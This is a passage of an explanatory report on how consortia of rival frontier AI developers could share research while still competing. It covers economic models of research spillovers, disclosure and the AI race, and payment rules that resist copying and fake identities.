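# Consortia of rival AI developers: how to share contributions and keep competition

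## What a consortium of rival AI developers would share, and why rivals hesitate

A consortium is a standing agreement under which separate organisations, often rivals, pool money, computing power, data or results for a shared purpose. The obvious members of an AI consortium would be the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI are among the largest. These companies sell competing products, recruit one another's researchers and keep many of their methods secret. They also face some of the same costs and dangers, and both researchers and company heads have proposed that they cooperate more closely. A consortium has to let members use one another's results while still leaving each a reason to outdo the rest.

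### What goes into a frontier model

Developing a frontier model requires computing power, or compute, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million, for research, training and serving customers combined. The developer also assembles data such as text, code and images, including material that earlier AI models generated. During training, the model repeatedly predicts parts of this data, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights determine how the trained model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The training method is everything that governs this process, including the model's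 design, the mix of data and the rule for adjusting the weights.

After this first stage, the developer refines the model for particular tasks, which is called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review, improvements increasingly come from post-training. A weight update is the difference between a model's weights before and after further training, and a developer can store and share it separately. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and what harm it could cause, take place throughout the process.

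A contribution to a consortium is anything a member adds that others can use: an idea, code, data, an experimental result, a trained component or computing power. Some of these are easier to share than others. Computing power has to be divided, because two firms cannot run different experiments on the same chip at full speed at the same time. Any number of firms can use a method at once, and since its description may fit in a few pages, it is easy to pass on and impossible to take back. A model's weights are the product of everything a firm spent on developing it, so the firm would probably share them last. Evaluations are the easiest to share, because they measure a model without directly improving it.

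### Why share, and why hold back

The most obvious reason to pool resources is cost. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argued that rising costs had already made frontier AI development unaffordable for academic groups, start-ups and nearly every company except four American giants, the AI firms in computing partnerships with them, and their Chinese equivalents. It proposed pooled funding for shared infrastructure as an alternative.

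AI developers spend much of their research money on finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs, the ones that produce released models, took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research. Rivals who keep their results secret presumably repeat some of each other's failed experiments, though these figures don't measure how many.

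Safety is another motive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race in which one company trims its safety spending to gain speed, its rivals follow, and all end up in much the same positions with riskier products. In the mathematical model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, but keeps the full benefit of better odds of winning the commercial prize.

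The same race makes rivals reluctant to share. A firm that discloses a better method gives up a lead, which can bring customers who find it costly to switch and early access to scarce talent and data. A lead is not always an advantage, though. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants can save money by learning from the front-runner's research, and sometimes do better as a result. Research is also hard to separate from product plans. And a member can free ride by taking everyone's results while withholding its own best work.

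Rivals also hesitate because they fear leaks. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a competitor can use it to acquire capabilities at far lower cost than developing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) later made a similar accusation and said such campaigns significantly shorten development times. Neither Anthropic nor the US government is a neutral source, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. Firms that can lose this much through a product open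 to customers will worry more about a channel that carries methods or weights. Collaboration between competitors may also attract antitrust scrutiny, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes.

Secrecy, however, protects a lead only for a while. Researchers change employers, gossip, and reconstruct each other's work from public hints, so some of the benefit of a firm's research reaches its rivals without payment. Economists call this a spillover. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A firm gives up less by contributing a secret to a consortium if it expects to lose that secret soon anyway, but rivals who expect to get the secret for nothing will also offer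 less in return.

Askell and colleagues supply a simple way to put these motives together. Suppose a firm thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $p$. Let $a$ be the firm's payoff if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if it takes without giving, and $d$ if neither cooperates. Cooperation is rational when

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

The condition was written for spending on safety, but it applies equally well to disclosing a method. Rearranged, it reads $p(a-c) > (1-p)(d-b)$. If taking without giving beats mutual sharing ($c > a$), and sharing alone is worse than no sharing at all ($d > b$), the condition fails for every value of $p$, so the firm won't share however much it trusts its rivals to do so. The consortium's rules then have to change the payoffs, for instance by rewarding contributors or by cutting off members who only take. Repeated dealings also help,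 since a firm that withholds results this year can lose access next year.

### Three firms and one training method

Suppose firms A, B and C belong to a consortium with a shared baseline, the current best version of a system, which all participants may build on. Firm A finds a better way to choose the data used early in a model's training. Tests confirm the gain, and the method enters the shared baseline. Firm B studies why it works and finds a better method, which supersedes A's in the baseline. Meanwhile, firm C has been working on a branch, a version developed separately from the shared baseline that may later send improvements back. B's method does not suit C's branch, which controls laboratory equipment, so C adopts A's.

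One way to decide what A should receive is a per-step rule, which pays for each accepted improvement according to how much it raised the score, on a price curve fixed in advance. A and B each collect once, and nobody has to argue about past contributions. But the rule doesn't pay for A's enabling value, which is what A's method did to make later progress possible or larger, beyond its own measured gain. It also pays C nothing, because C's branch does not appear in the baseline's score. If A foresees this, it may do better to keep the method to itself and use it in its own products until rivals catch up.

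The alternative is persistent credit, which is payment or recognition that a contributor keeps after the contribution is superseded. One form is a royalty, which pays A for the part of B's later gain that depends on A's work. A and B will disagree about how large that part is, and examining the finished system may not settle the disagreement, because A's method is no longer in it. A's work helped B reach the discovery, but B might have reached it anyway. If the royalty comes out of B's reward, B also has less reason to look for improvements.

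Lasting credit also gives participants a reason to create fake identities, secretly running several accounts to collect more pay or credit. A participant could submit a deliberately weak version under one name, replace it with a better one under another, and collect a royalty on its own improvement.

It is just as unclear who may use which contributions. A may have agreed to help build the common system without agreeing to let C, perhaps a direct competitor, use A's method in a separate product. Unless C reports the reuse, A may never learn of it. C may also improve the method in ways that would make it useful to the baseline again.

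A consortium's founders would have to settle at least seven things before A had any reason to join:

- What members share. B could improve on A's method only because A revealed enough to show why it worked. A finished component might have served C while teaching B very little.
- When they share it. A disclosure rule says when members must show results to others: at once, at the end, or never. Early disclosure lets B build on A sooner, but may also tempt B to drop a different line of work that would have led further.
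- Who may join, and whether a member that contributes nothing may stay.
- How the consortium pays credit: by the step or through royalties, and in money, compute, early access or recognition.
- How branches separate and rejoin. C needs permission to depart from the baseline, and some technical means of sending improvements back to a system that has changed in the meantime.
- Who holds merge rights, the power to decide which contributions enter the shared baseline. If B holds them, A has to trust its competitor's judgement on whether B's method is really better.
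- Who gets the result. Members might receive the final weights, only the methods, or access to a running service, with or without the right to sell rival products.

These choices constrain one another. Immediate disclosure is a much greater sacrifice for A if A's credit ends when its contribution is replaced, and generous, lasting credit is hard to combine with anonymous or open membership.

### What rivals had agreed to share by December 2026

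So far the leading developers have cooperated mostly on safety. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that began in July 2023. In June 2026 its director told a US congressional subcommittee that it had six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All the member firms had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement by March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, but does not list training methods or weights.

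By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The update does not break the exchanges down by firm, so readers cannot tell whether some members mostly received information without contributing much. The full agreement is not public, and a commenter on an online discussion site points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the firms enforce it. The commenter still sees promise in private channels, because companies might show rivals safety research that they would hesitate to publish.

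Rivals also sell each other compute. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Rivals sign joint statements too. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development.

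A more ambitious plan, for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* disclosed talks among the three companies. OpenAI confirmed two days later that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. No report of a launch had appeared by early December.

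The planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), lists the authority's planned tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for incident reports, accrediting auditors, and specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided who could join, or whether the authority would run tests itself alongside the US government's testing centre.

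Membership is already contentious. The head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Enforcement is also unsettled, since the planned authority would start without a government regulator behind it that could impose real sanctions. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally rate self-regulation in the US nuclear power industry above the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear industry has such a regulator.

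None of the tasks on its list is joint development. Under a safety standard, A, B and C would agree on tests for models that each had built alone, and A would keep its training method to itself. Under joint development, B and C would use A's method to make their own models better products. A safety standard leaves competition over capability largely intact, which is why Askell and colleagues could recommend it to companies that intended to keep competing. It also avoids most of the seven choices, since a common test does not require anyone to pay A for an idea or decide whether C may reuse it.

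Safety information and competitive information sometimes overlap. The Forum's 2025 announcement includes "capability advances" among the things members may discuss, and Epoch AI describes how news of one lab's achievement can by itself spur others to reproduce it. When a developer warns rivals that a model has acquired a dangerous skill, the rivals also learn that the skill is within reach.

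## Economic models of when rivals gain from sharing research

In the 1980s, economists began to ask whether competitors do more or less research when they pool it. They had in mind programmes such as ESPRIT in Europe and MCC in the United States, in which computer and chip makers did research together while still competing in the market. The economists used models to prove what would follow if firms had certain costs and information and always chose the most profitable option. Such a proof can show that a rule would fail even among perfectly rational members, or identify the one quantity on which success depends. It doesn't establish whether real firms resemble the modelled ones, and most of these models leave out something that matters a great deal in AI.

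### Two firms and a spillover

Much of this work builds on an article by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. In its model, two firms sell the same product at a price of $a - bQ$, where $Q$ is their total output, so the price falls as they sell more. Before production, each firm $i$ does an amount $x_i$ of research, which lowers its own unit cost by $x_i$ and its rival's by $\beta x_i$. Firm $i$'s unit cost is therefore $A - x_i - \beta x_j$, where $x_j$ is its rival's research. The spillover $\beta$ ranges from 0, when none of the benefit of research leaks to the rival, to 1, when all of it does. Research costs firm $i$ $\gamma x_i^2/2$, so each extra unit of research costs more than the last.

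The firms always compete over output. What varies is whether each sets its research alone or the two set it together to maximise their joint profit. Working backwards from the competition over output, firm $i$ will produce

$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}.$$

Most of the results below depend on the term $(2\beta - 1)$. A unit of research by firm $j$ lowers firm $i$'s cost by $\beta$, which raises $i$'s output by $2\beta/3b$. It also lowers $j$'s own cost by a full unit, making $j$ a tougher competitor and reducing $i$'s output by $1/3b$. The two effects cancel at $\beta = 0.5$. Each firm's research helps its rival on balance when $\beta$ is higher and hurts it when $\beta$ is lower.

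A firm that decides alone ignores this effect on the other. Firms that decide together count it, so they do more research than before if it helps the rival and less if it hurts. The solutions are

$$x_{\text{separate}} = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (2-\beta)(1+\beta)}, \qquad x_{\text{joint}} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (1+\beta)^2},$$

and they coincide when $2-\beta = 1+\beta$, which again gives one half. To see the size of the effect, take $a = 120$, $A = 60$, $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. These values are purely illustrative.

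| Spillover $\beta$ | How firms choose research | Research per firm | Fall in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 15.8 | 18.9 | 67.4 | 443 |
| 0.2 | Jointly | 9.5 | 11.4 | 72.4 | 476 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 10.5 | 18.9 | 67.4 | 582 |
| 0.8 | Jointly | 18.8 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 625 |
| 1 | Separately | 8.6 | 17.1 | 68.6 | 588 |
| 1 | Jointly | 24.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 720 |

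With a spillover of 0.2, firms that decide on research jointly cut it by 40%, and customers pay more. With a spillover of 0.8, they raise it by 78%, and customers pay less. Profits rise by about 7% in both cases, so firms would be equally keen to form either consortium, and an outsider can't tell from their enthusiasm whether it would slow research or speed it up.

The benefit to customers also depends on the firms continuing to compete. If the two firms with a spillover of 0.8 also agreed on output, each would do still more research (22.7), because they would keep more of the gain. But they would produce less and charge 69.6, which is more than customers pay without any cooperation.

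In a correction under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) listed factors that affect the spillover. Early, general research spills over more than work on a specific product, and standardised products make others' results easier to use. By this reasoning, a general training method would have a higher $\beta$ than the tuning of one company's coding assistant, so rivals have a better case for setting budgets together for the training method. The spillover also depends on the agreement itself, because members of a research venture learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them. A value of $\beta = 1$ means perfect communication, for instance in a common laboratory.

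### Sharing everything while deciding separately

A consortium with a strict disclosure rule pushes the spillover towards 1. The sharing can backfire if each member still sets its own research budget, as may well happen. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* that such a venture leads to less technical improvement and higher prices than independent research does. They found that the combined benefit to customers and firms is highest when members share everything and also choose their research together. This holds when firms compete by choosing quantities, and in most cases when they compete on price.

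The 1988 formulas give the same pattern. If firms with a spillover of 0.2 start to share everything but still choose how much research to do separately, each cuts its research from 15.8 units to 8.6, because its findings now lower its rival's costs as much as its own. The price rises slightly, but the firms are better off because each gets the other's results and spends much less. If they also choose research together, each does 24 units and the price falls to 48.

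But joint research budgets are hard to enforce. Suppose both firms promise 24 units and one secretly does only 10.5, its most profitable response. It earns 882 instead of 720, and the firm that kept its promise earns 416. Each would earn 588 if neither kept the agreement. These payoffs fail the condition for cooperation that Askell and colleagues proposed, however likely a firm thinks its partner is to keep its promise. A member can also cheat without cutting its budget, for example by sending its weaker researchers to the joint project, a risk that the economist Paul Geroski pointed out in 1995.

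Firms can share some of their research and keep the rest private. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both, with each kind of research making the other more productive. The shared part takes between 20% and 80% of the total and grows with the spillover. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, show that splitting a single consortium into several competing ones sometimes lowers prices, and that in those cases exactly two is the best number.

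### Getting members to reveal unfinished work

In these models, research leaks at a fixed rate, and firms don't choose when to disclose it. In practice, a firm with half of a breakthrough can announce it or keep it secret and try for the other half. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) models that decision. A project consists of steps, and nobody can start a step without the solutions to the ones before it. The first participant to publish a solution to a step receives a reward set in advance. Participants work independently and take a random amount of time to solve a step. Whoever solves one can publish at once, or withhold the solution and start on the next step while the others are still working on the previous one.

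Suppose two equally able researchers are working on the same two steps, which carry rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the second step takes twice as long on average. If both publish promptly, each can expect half the total reward. But one of them might hold back the solution to the first step, hoping to publish both together.

- Half the time the other researcher solves the first step first, publishes it and takes $R_1$. The two then have equal chances at $R_2$.
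- Half the time the withholder gets there first. It then has a one-in-three chance of finishing the second step before its rival finishes the first, since the rival's step is twice as easy. If it succeeds, it collects both rewards.
- If it fails, the rival takes $R_1$ and they again have equal chances at $R_2$.

The withholder expects $(2R_1 + 7R_2)/12$ in total, which is more than half the combined reward only if $R_2 > 4R_1$. If the rewards are 1 and 5, withholding yields an expected 3.08, compared with 3 for prompt publication. If they are 2 and 4, withholding yields only 2.67, so both researchers publish.

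Banerjee and colleagues extend this to any number of participants and any number of steps in a line. Let $s_u$ be the simplicity of step $u$ (the higher it is, the sooner people solve the step), and let $\alpha$ be the most able participant's share of the group's total ability. Prompt publication is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while the others keep to it, if for every earlier step $u$ and later step $v$

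$$R_u s_u \geq \alpha R_v s_v.$$

Rewards proportional to a step's expected time always meet this condition, because $R_u s_u$ is then the same for all steps and $\alpha$ is below 1. A planner can therefore reward people fairly for difficulty and still get prompt sharing.

The condition is also harder to meet when firms differ in ability. Among three equal firms, $\alpha$ is one third, so no firm has a reason to hide an early step as long as the step earns at least a third of its proportional reward. If one firm has 60% of the ability, the early step must earn at least 60%, because that firm has the best chance of getting through several steps in secret. A planner who pays in proportion to estimated difficulty also has less room for error. The planner can misjudge each step's simplicity by up to 50% with three equal firms, but by only 25% when one firm has 60% of the ability.

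Withholding results can greatly slow a project. Suppose $n$ equally able participants must complete $m$ steps, each of which takes one participant a month on average. If they share each step promptly, they finish in $m/n$ months on average. If the whole reward is for completing the last step, everyone withholds, and a long project takes time roughly proportional to $m$ however many people join.

The condition for prompt sharing is stricter when several steps are open at once, and the rewards that secure sharing can also lead everyone to work on the same step. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with ten participants, each much better at one step than at the rest. Finishing takes 5 units of time on average if they all work on the same step at once, but at most 2.9 if each sticks to their speciality. This loss disappears when participants differ only in general ability, and any equilibrium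 with prompt sharing is then also the fastest way to finish. Researchers have looked for the same crowding among real people in controlled experiments on disclosure.

The assumption that fits AI worst is that participants earn nothing from a solution except the reward. A developer with a better training method can use it in its own products immediately, so a consortium would have to pay for the advantage the developer loses by sharing it, as well as for the difficulty of the work. The consortium would also have to list the steps and set their rewards in advance, which may suit a known engineering problem but is poorly suited to a search for new ideas. Paying for measured improvements avoids the list but raises other difficulties.

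Penalties for delay have the same problem. Curello and Sinander (2021), in *Screening for Breakthroughs*, study someone who privately learns of a breakthrough and would rather not disclose it. In the simplest case, the best policy is to set a deadline, treat the person generously until then, and treat them poorly afterward if they have disclosed nothing. But Curello and Sinander assume that the person cannot use the breakthrough without being noticed, and a consortium of AI developers would have to worry about secret use.

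### When small improvements hurt everyone

A consortium might not want to force members to disclose everything, even if it could. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) models a group of identical members who share one technology and divide their resources between improving it and using it. AI developers make a similar choice when they divide chips between research and serving customers. In the model, improvements arrive at random and vary in size, and members cannot see each other's effort. As the technology improves, using it earns more, so members give up more earnings when they put resources into research.

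A small improvement then lets everyone earn a little more from the current technology, and everyone moves some effort from research to use. If this shift is large enough, all the members end up worse off than they would have been without the improvement, because they have given up some of their chance of a large one. Curello proves that this can happen only if research becomes more costly as the technology improves and the size of improvements is unpredictable. In the simplest version of the model, if innovations are rare and the group is large, every innovation except the last does harm.

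Curello then lets members secretly discard an innovation after seeing its size. Because the members are identical, an innovation that would hurt the finder would also hurt the others, so the finder discards only innovations that would make the group worse off. Members also have more reason to keep working when they know that trivial improvements will not interrupt the work. When all members behave alike, effort and payoffs are at least as high as under forced disclosure, and payoffs are strictly higher whenever forced disclosure would have made members share harmful innovations. If the group is large enough and innovations vary enough in size, members do better with the right to discard than in any equilibrium under forced disclosure, including those in which they coordinate on different roles.

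Forced disclosure does not eliminate free riding. Members still stop all research once the technology is good enough that a lone researcher would stop. In the simplest version of the model, a group of five stops at a fifth of the quality it should reach.

These results seem to contradict Banerjee and colleagues' model, in which participants should publish everything immediately. But those participants earn only by solving the next step, so progress never gives them a reason to stop and profit from what they have. Which model is closer to a consortium depends on what its members do with a small gain. If they mostly need it to continue their research, prompt disclosure helps. If it leads them to move chips from research to sales, a rule that admits only substantial gains to the shared baseline may do better. That rule would only roughly approximate Curello's, because a simple minimum size does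 not always identify the best gains to discard.

The members in Curello's model also do not compete. In a consortium of rivals, the firm that found a slightly better way to choose training data would secretly use it rather than discard it. Curello shows that the main result still holds if members hide innovations instead of destroying them, as long as they cannot secretly refine what they hide, and reports a companion paper that relaxes this condition in the simplest version of the model. But among competitors, a right to discard innovations would in practice let firms keep them for their own use, and the finder's interests would no longer match the group's.

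### Shared findings and the race between AI developers

In all these models, more research is good, and in the 1988 model firms always choose less of it than would be best for society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* drops the assumption that more is better. Three identical labs go through a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the exposure to danger, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2.5.

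When the labs race, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 6%. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% share is an assumption, and the author chose the strength of the contest to reproduce it. The calibration therefore shows how strong the contest must be for labs to race that fast, but does not predict that they will.

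The race differs from the common rule because the labs compete for the prize and because each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds. How much each factor matters depends on which one the calculation removes first and on how dangerous full speed is.

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
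| Share due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order in which the forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Removing either force therefore also removes much of the other's effect. The headline figure of over 90% holds only for one order and the higher level of risk. At the lower level, the contest explains less than half the gap on average.

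Full and immediate sharing removes both forces. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all three work from the same frontier. One lab's research then brings forward every lab's arrival by the same amount, so no lab can get ahead, and each has a one-third chance of winning the prize whatever it does. The danger that a lab's research adds also becomes part of this common path. When one lab changes its research, the danger and the arrival date each move by a third as much as they would if all three labs made the same change. The ratio between the two effects is unchanged, so each lab makes the same trade-off as under the common rule, and the labs slow down without agreeing on speed.

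This is close to what Kamien and colleagues found. In both models, firms that share everything and decide separately lose the lead they would have gained from research. For ordinary products, the result is less improvement and higher prices, but in the AI race it is more time to make the technology safe. A consortium can rely on this loss of incentive to slow progress, but has to make up for it if it wants faster progress.

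Actual sharing would fall short of the ideal. A lab that makes a discovery keeps a head start until it publishes, research that stays private revives the race, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. The result also assumes that the labs are equal and ignores what they earn from customers while the research is under way.

### How well frontier AI fits

The number of firms matters in all these models, but its effect varies. In the AI race calibration, two labs would put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, additional members make prompt sharing easier to secure if they reduce the strongest firm's share of total ability. In Curello's model, they make free riding worse. The 1988 article covers only two firms, but its authors later noted that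 another economist had extended the results to a wide class of industries with more firms.

Frontier developers are not equal, as most of the proofs assume they are. In the race calibration, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with one third of the time if all three share. Such a lab would join a consortium only if it expected enough extra safety, or enough useful research from the others, to make up for its lower chance of winning. It might also gain more from keeping a weaker rival out than from anything it could learn from that rival.

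Secrecy makes nearly every arrangement that works in theory harder to carry out. A consortium has to verify what members spend if it sets budgets jointly, and detect what they withhold if it requires full sharing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a two-firm model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to sustain restraint. Leaks, however, raise the spillover and so strengthen the case for deciding on research together. Labs have reproduced one another's results quickly, which suggests that a good deal leaks but does not show that $\beta$ is above one half. The 1988 model also does not account for delays. If a method reaches rivals in full after a year, when its discoverer has already won the customers, the effect is more like that of a small spillover than a large one.

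Firms that decide together take account of how each one's research affects the others, whether it lowers their costs or endangers them. They would therefore do more research than separate firms when spillovers are high and the danger is small, but less when the danger is great. The product-market models contain no catastrophe, and the race model contains no prices or customers and counts only the labs' own losses, so none of them can be used to judge whether a consortium that made AI cheaper to develop would be worth the added risk. Data from real research ventures can test the predictions about costs and research effort, but no past venture carried a comparable danger.

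## Payment rules that keep credit after an idea is superseded

Banerjee and colleagues' model requires a consortium to list and price the steps of its research in advance. A consortium that can't do this can instead pay for whatever raises the score of the shared baseline. Such a rule has to withstand members who copy others' work, use fake identities or split their own work into pieces. It should also leave contributors some credit after a better idea replaces theirs.

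Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study which payment rules can keep credit for superseded ideas in what they call an open frontier challenge. A sponsor publishes a problem, a program that scores solutions, and a budget. Anyone may submit under as many names as they like. A submission that beats the best score becomes public at once and serves as the next baseline, and nobody judges what it is worth or whose work it built on. Nothing therefore stops participants from using fake identities or copying, which makes it harder to design rules for this setting than for a consortium whose members have signed a contract. Zanolini and Le ask whether a participant could earn more through a trick if everyone else's steps stayed the same. Their proofs don't predict how hard people would work under a rule, or whether they would keep a discovery to themselves.

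### Rules that reward tricks

Suppose Carol raises the score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it from 4 to 9 and then from 9 to 14. The table shows what each earns under five rules, and what happens when somebody uses a trick that adds little or no progress.

| Rule | Honest pay | Trick | Pay after the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to whoever holds the best score | Carol $0, Alice $1,000 | A copier adds 0.01 to Alice's version | Carol $0, Alice $0, copier $1,000 |
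| Prizes of $600 and $400 for the largest total gains | Carol $400, Alice $600 | Alice submits her two steps under two names | Carol $0, Alice $1,000 |
| A raffle pool of $600, shared equally by everyone who gained at least 3 | Carol $300, Alice $300 | Alice submits her two steps under two names | Carol $200, Alice $400 |
| $100 per point, plus a $50 bonus per step | Carol $450, Alice $1,100 | Alice cuts one step in two | Carol $450, Alice $1,150 |
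| $100 per point | Carol $400, Alice $1,000 | Any of these | Carol $400, Alice $1,000, copier $1 |

Winner-take-all fails because it pays only for the last step, however small. Ranked prizes and the raffle pay per name, so Alice can gain at Carol's expense by using two names. If Alice could also split her steps at any score, she could spread her 10 points over three names and take three of the raffle's four shares. The bonus pays per step, so splitting one step into ten would earn her nine extra bonuses.

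In 2006, the winner-take-all Netflix Prize offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting users' film ratings. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, objected that the contest gave competitors a strong reason to hide their techniques and wasted the losers' work. A 9.9% improvement earned nothing, and a 20% improvement earned no more than a 10% one. They proposed a contest that publishes the current best model, lets anyone modify it, and pays for each modification according to how much it improves the predictions. Zanolini and Le work out what this per-step rule, the last one in the table, can guarantee.

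### Paying each step for its own gain

The sponsor starts by fixing a price curve $\Phi$, which assigns a value in dollars to every score and never falls as the score rises. A step that raises the score from $a$ to $b$ earns

$$\Phi(b) - \Phi(a).$$

Suppose a participant cuts this step at two intermediate scores, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The three pieces earn

$$[\Phi(y_1) - \Phi(a)] + [\Phi(y_2) - \Phi(y_1)] + [\Phi(b) - \Phi(y_2)] = \Phi(b) - \Phi(a).$$

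Splitting a step into smaller pieces doesn't change the total payment. At $100 per point, Alice's step from 4 to 9 earns $500. If she splits it at 6, the pieces earn $200 and $300, which also total $500. This holds for any number of pieces because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once when the payments are summed. The total is also the same if different people submit the pieces, since the formula doesn't depend on who submits them.

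Many other rules also base payment only on a step's starting and ending scores, but they all reward either splitting steps or combining them. For example, if a rule pays the square of the gain, one step of 10 earns $100 and ten steps of 1 earn $10 in total, so participants would save up their progress. To see why only the per-step rule avoids this problem, let $r(y,z)$ be the payment for a step from $y$ to $z$. If neither splitting nor combining steps ever increases the total payment, then $r(y,w) = r(y,z) + r(z,w)$ for every intermediate score $z$. Define $\Phi(x)$ as the payment for going from the starting score straight to $x$, and it follows that $r(y,z) = \Phi(z) - \Phi(y)$. This half of the proof assumes that participants can stop at any intermediate score. That is true of a mathematical bound, which anyone can state in a weaker form, but a weaker version of a training method may take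 as much work as the full one. The per-step rule's guarantees don't need this assumption.

The cancellation also gives the budget condition. If the score starts at $s_0$ and ends at $x_n$, the sponsor pays $\Phi(x_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ in total, whatever happened in between. A budget $B$ is therefore always sufficient exactly when

$$\sup_x \Phi(x) - \Phi(s_0) \leq B,$$

where the first term is the highest value the curve can reach. A sponsor with $2,000 who pays $100 per point has to stop at 20 points. If the score has no natural limit, the curve has to flatten out, which means paying less for later progress. The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of rule, since a price per point and a price per percentage improvement can divide the same budget very differently between early and late contributors.

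A later improvement can't reduce anyone's earlier pay, because each payment depends only on two scores that exist when the step enters the baseline. When firm B's method supersedes firm A's, A keeps what it earned, and B is paid only for its improvement over A's score. This is the weakest form of persistent credit, because A's payment doesn't grow when others build on its work.

### Luck and the submission fee

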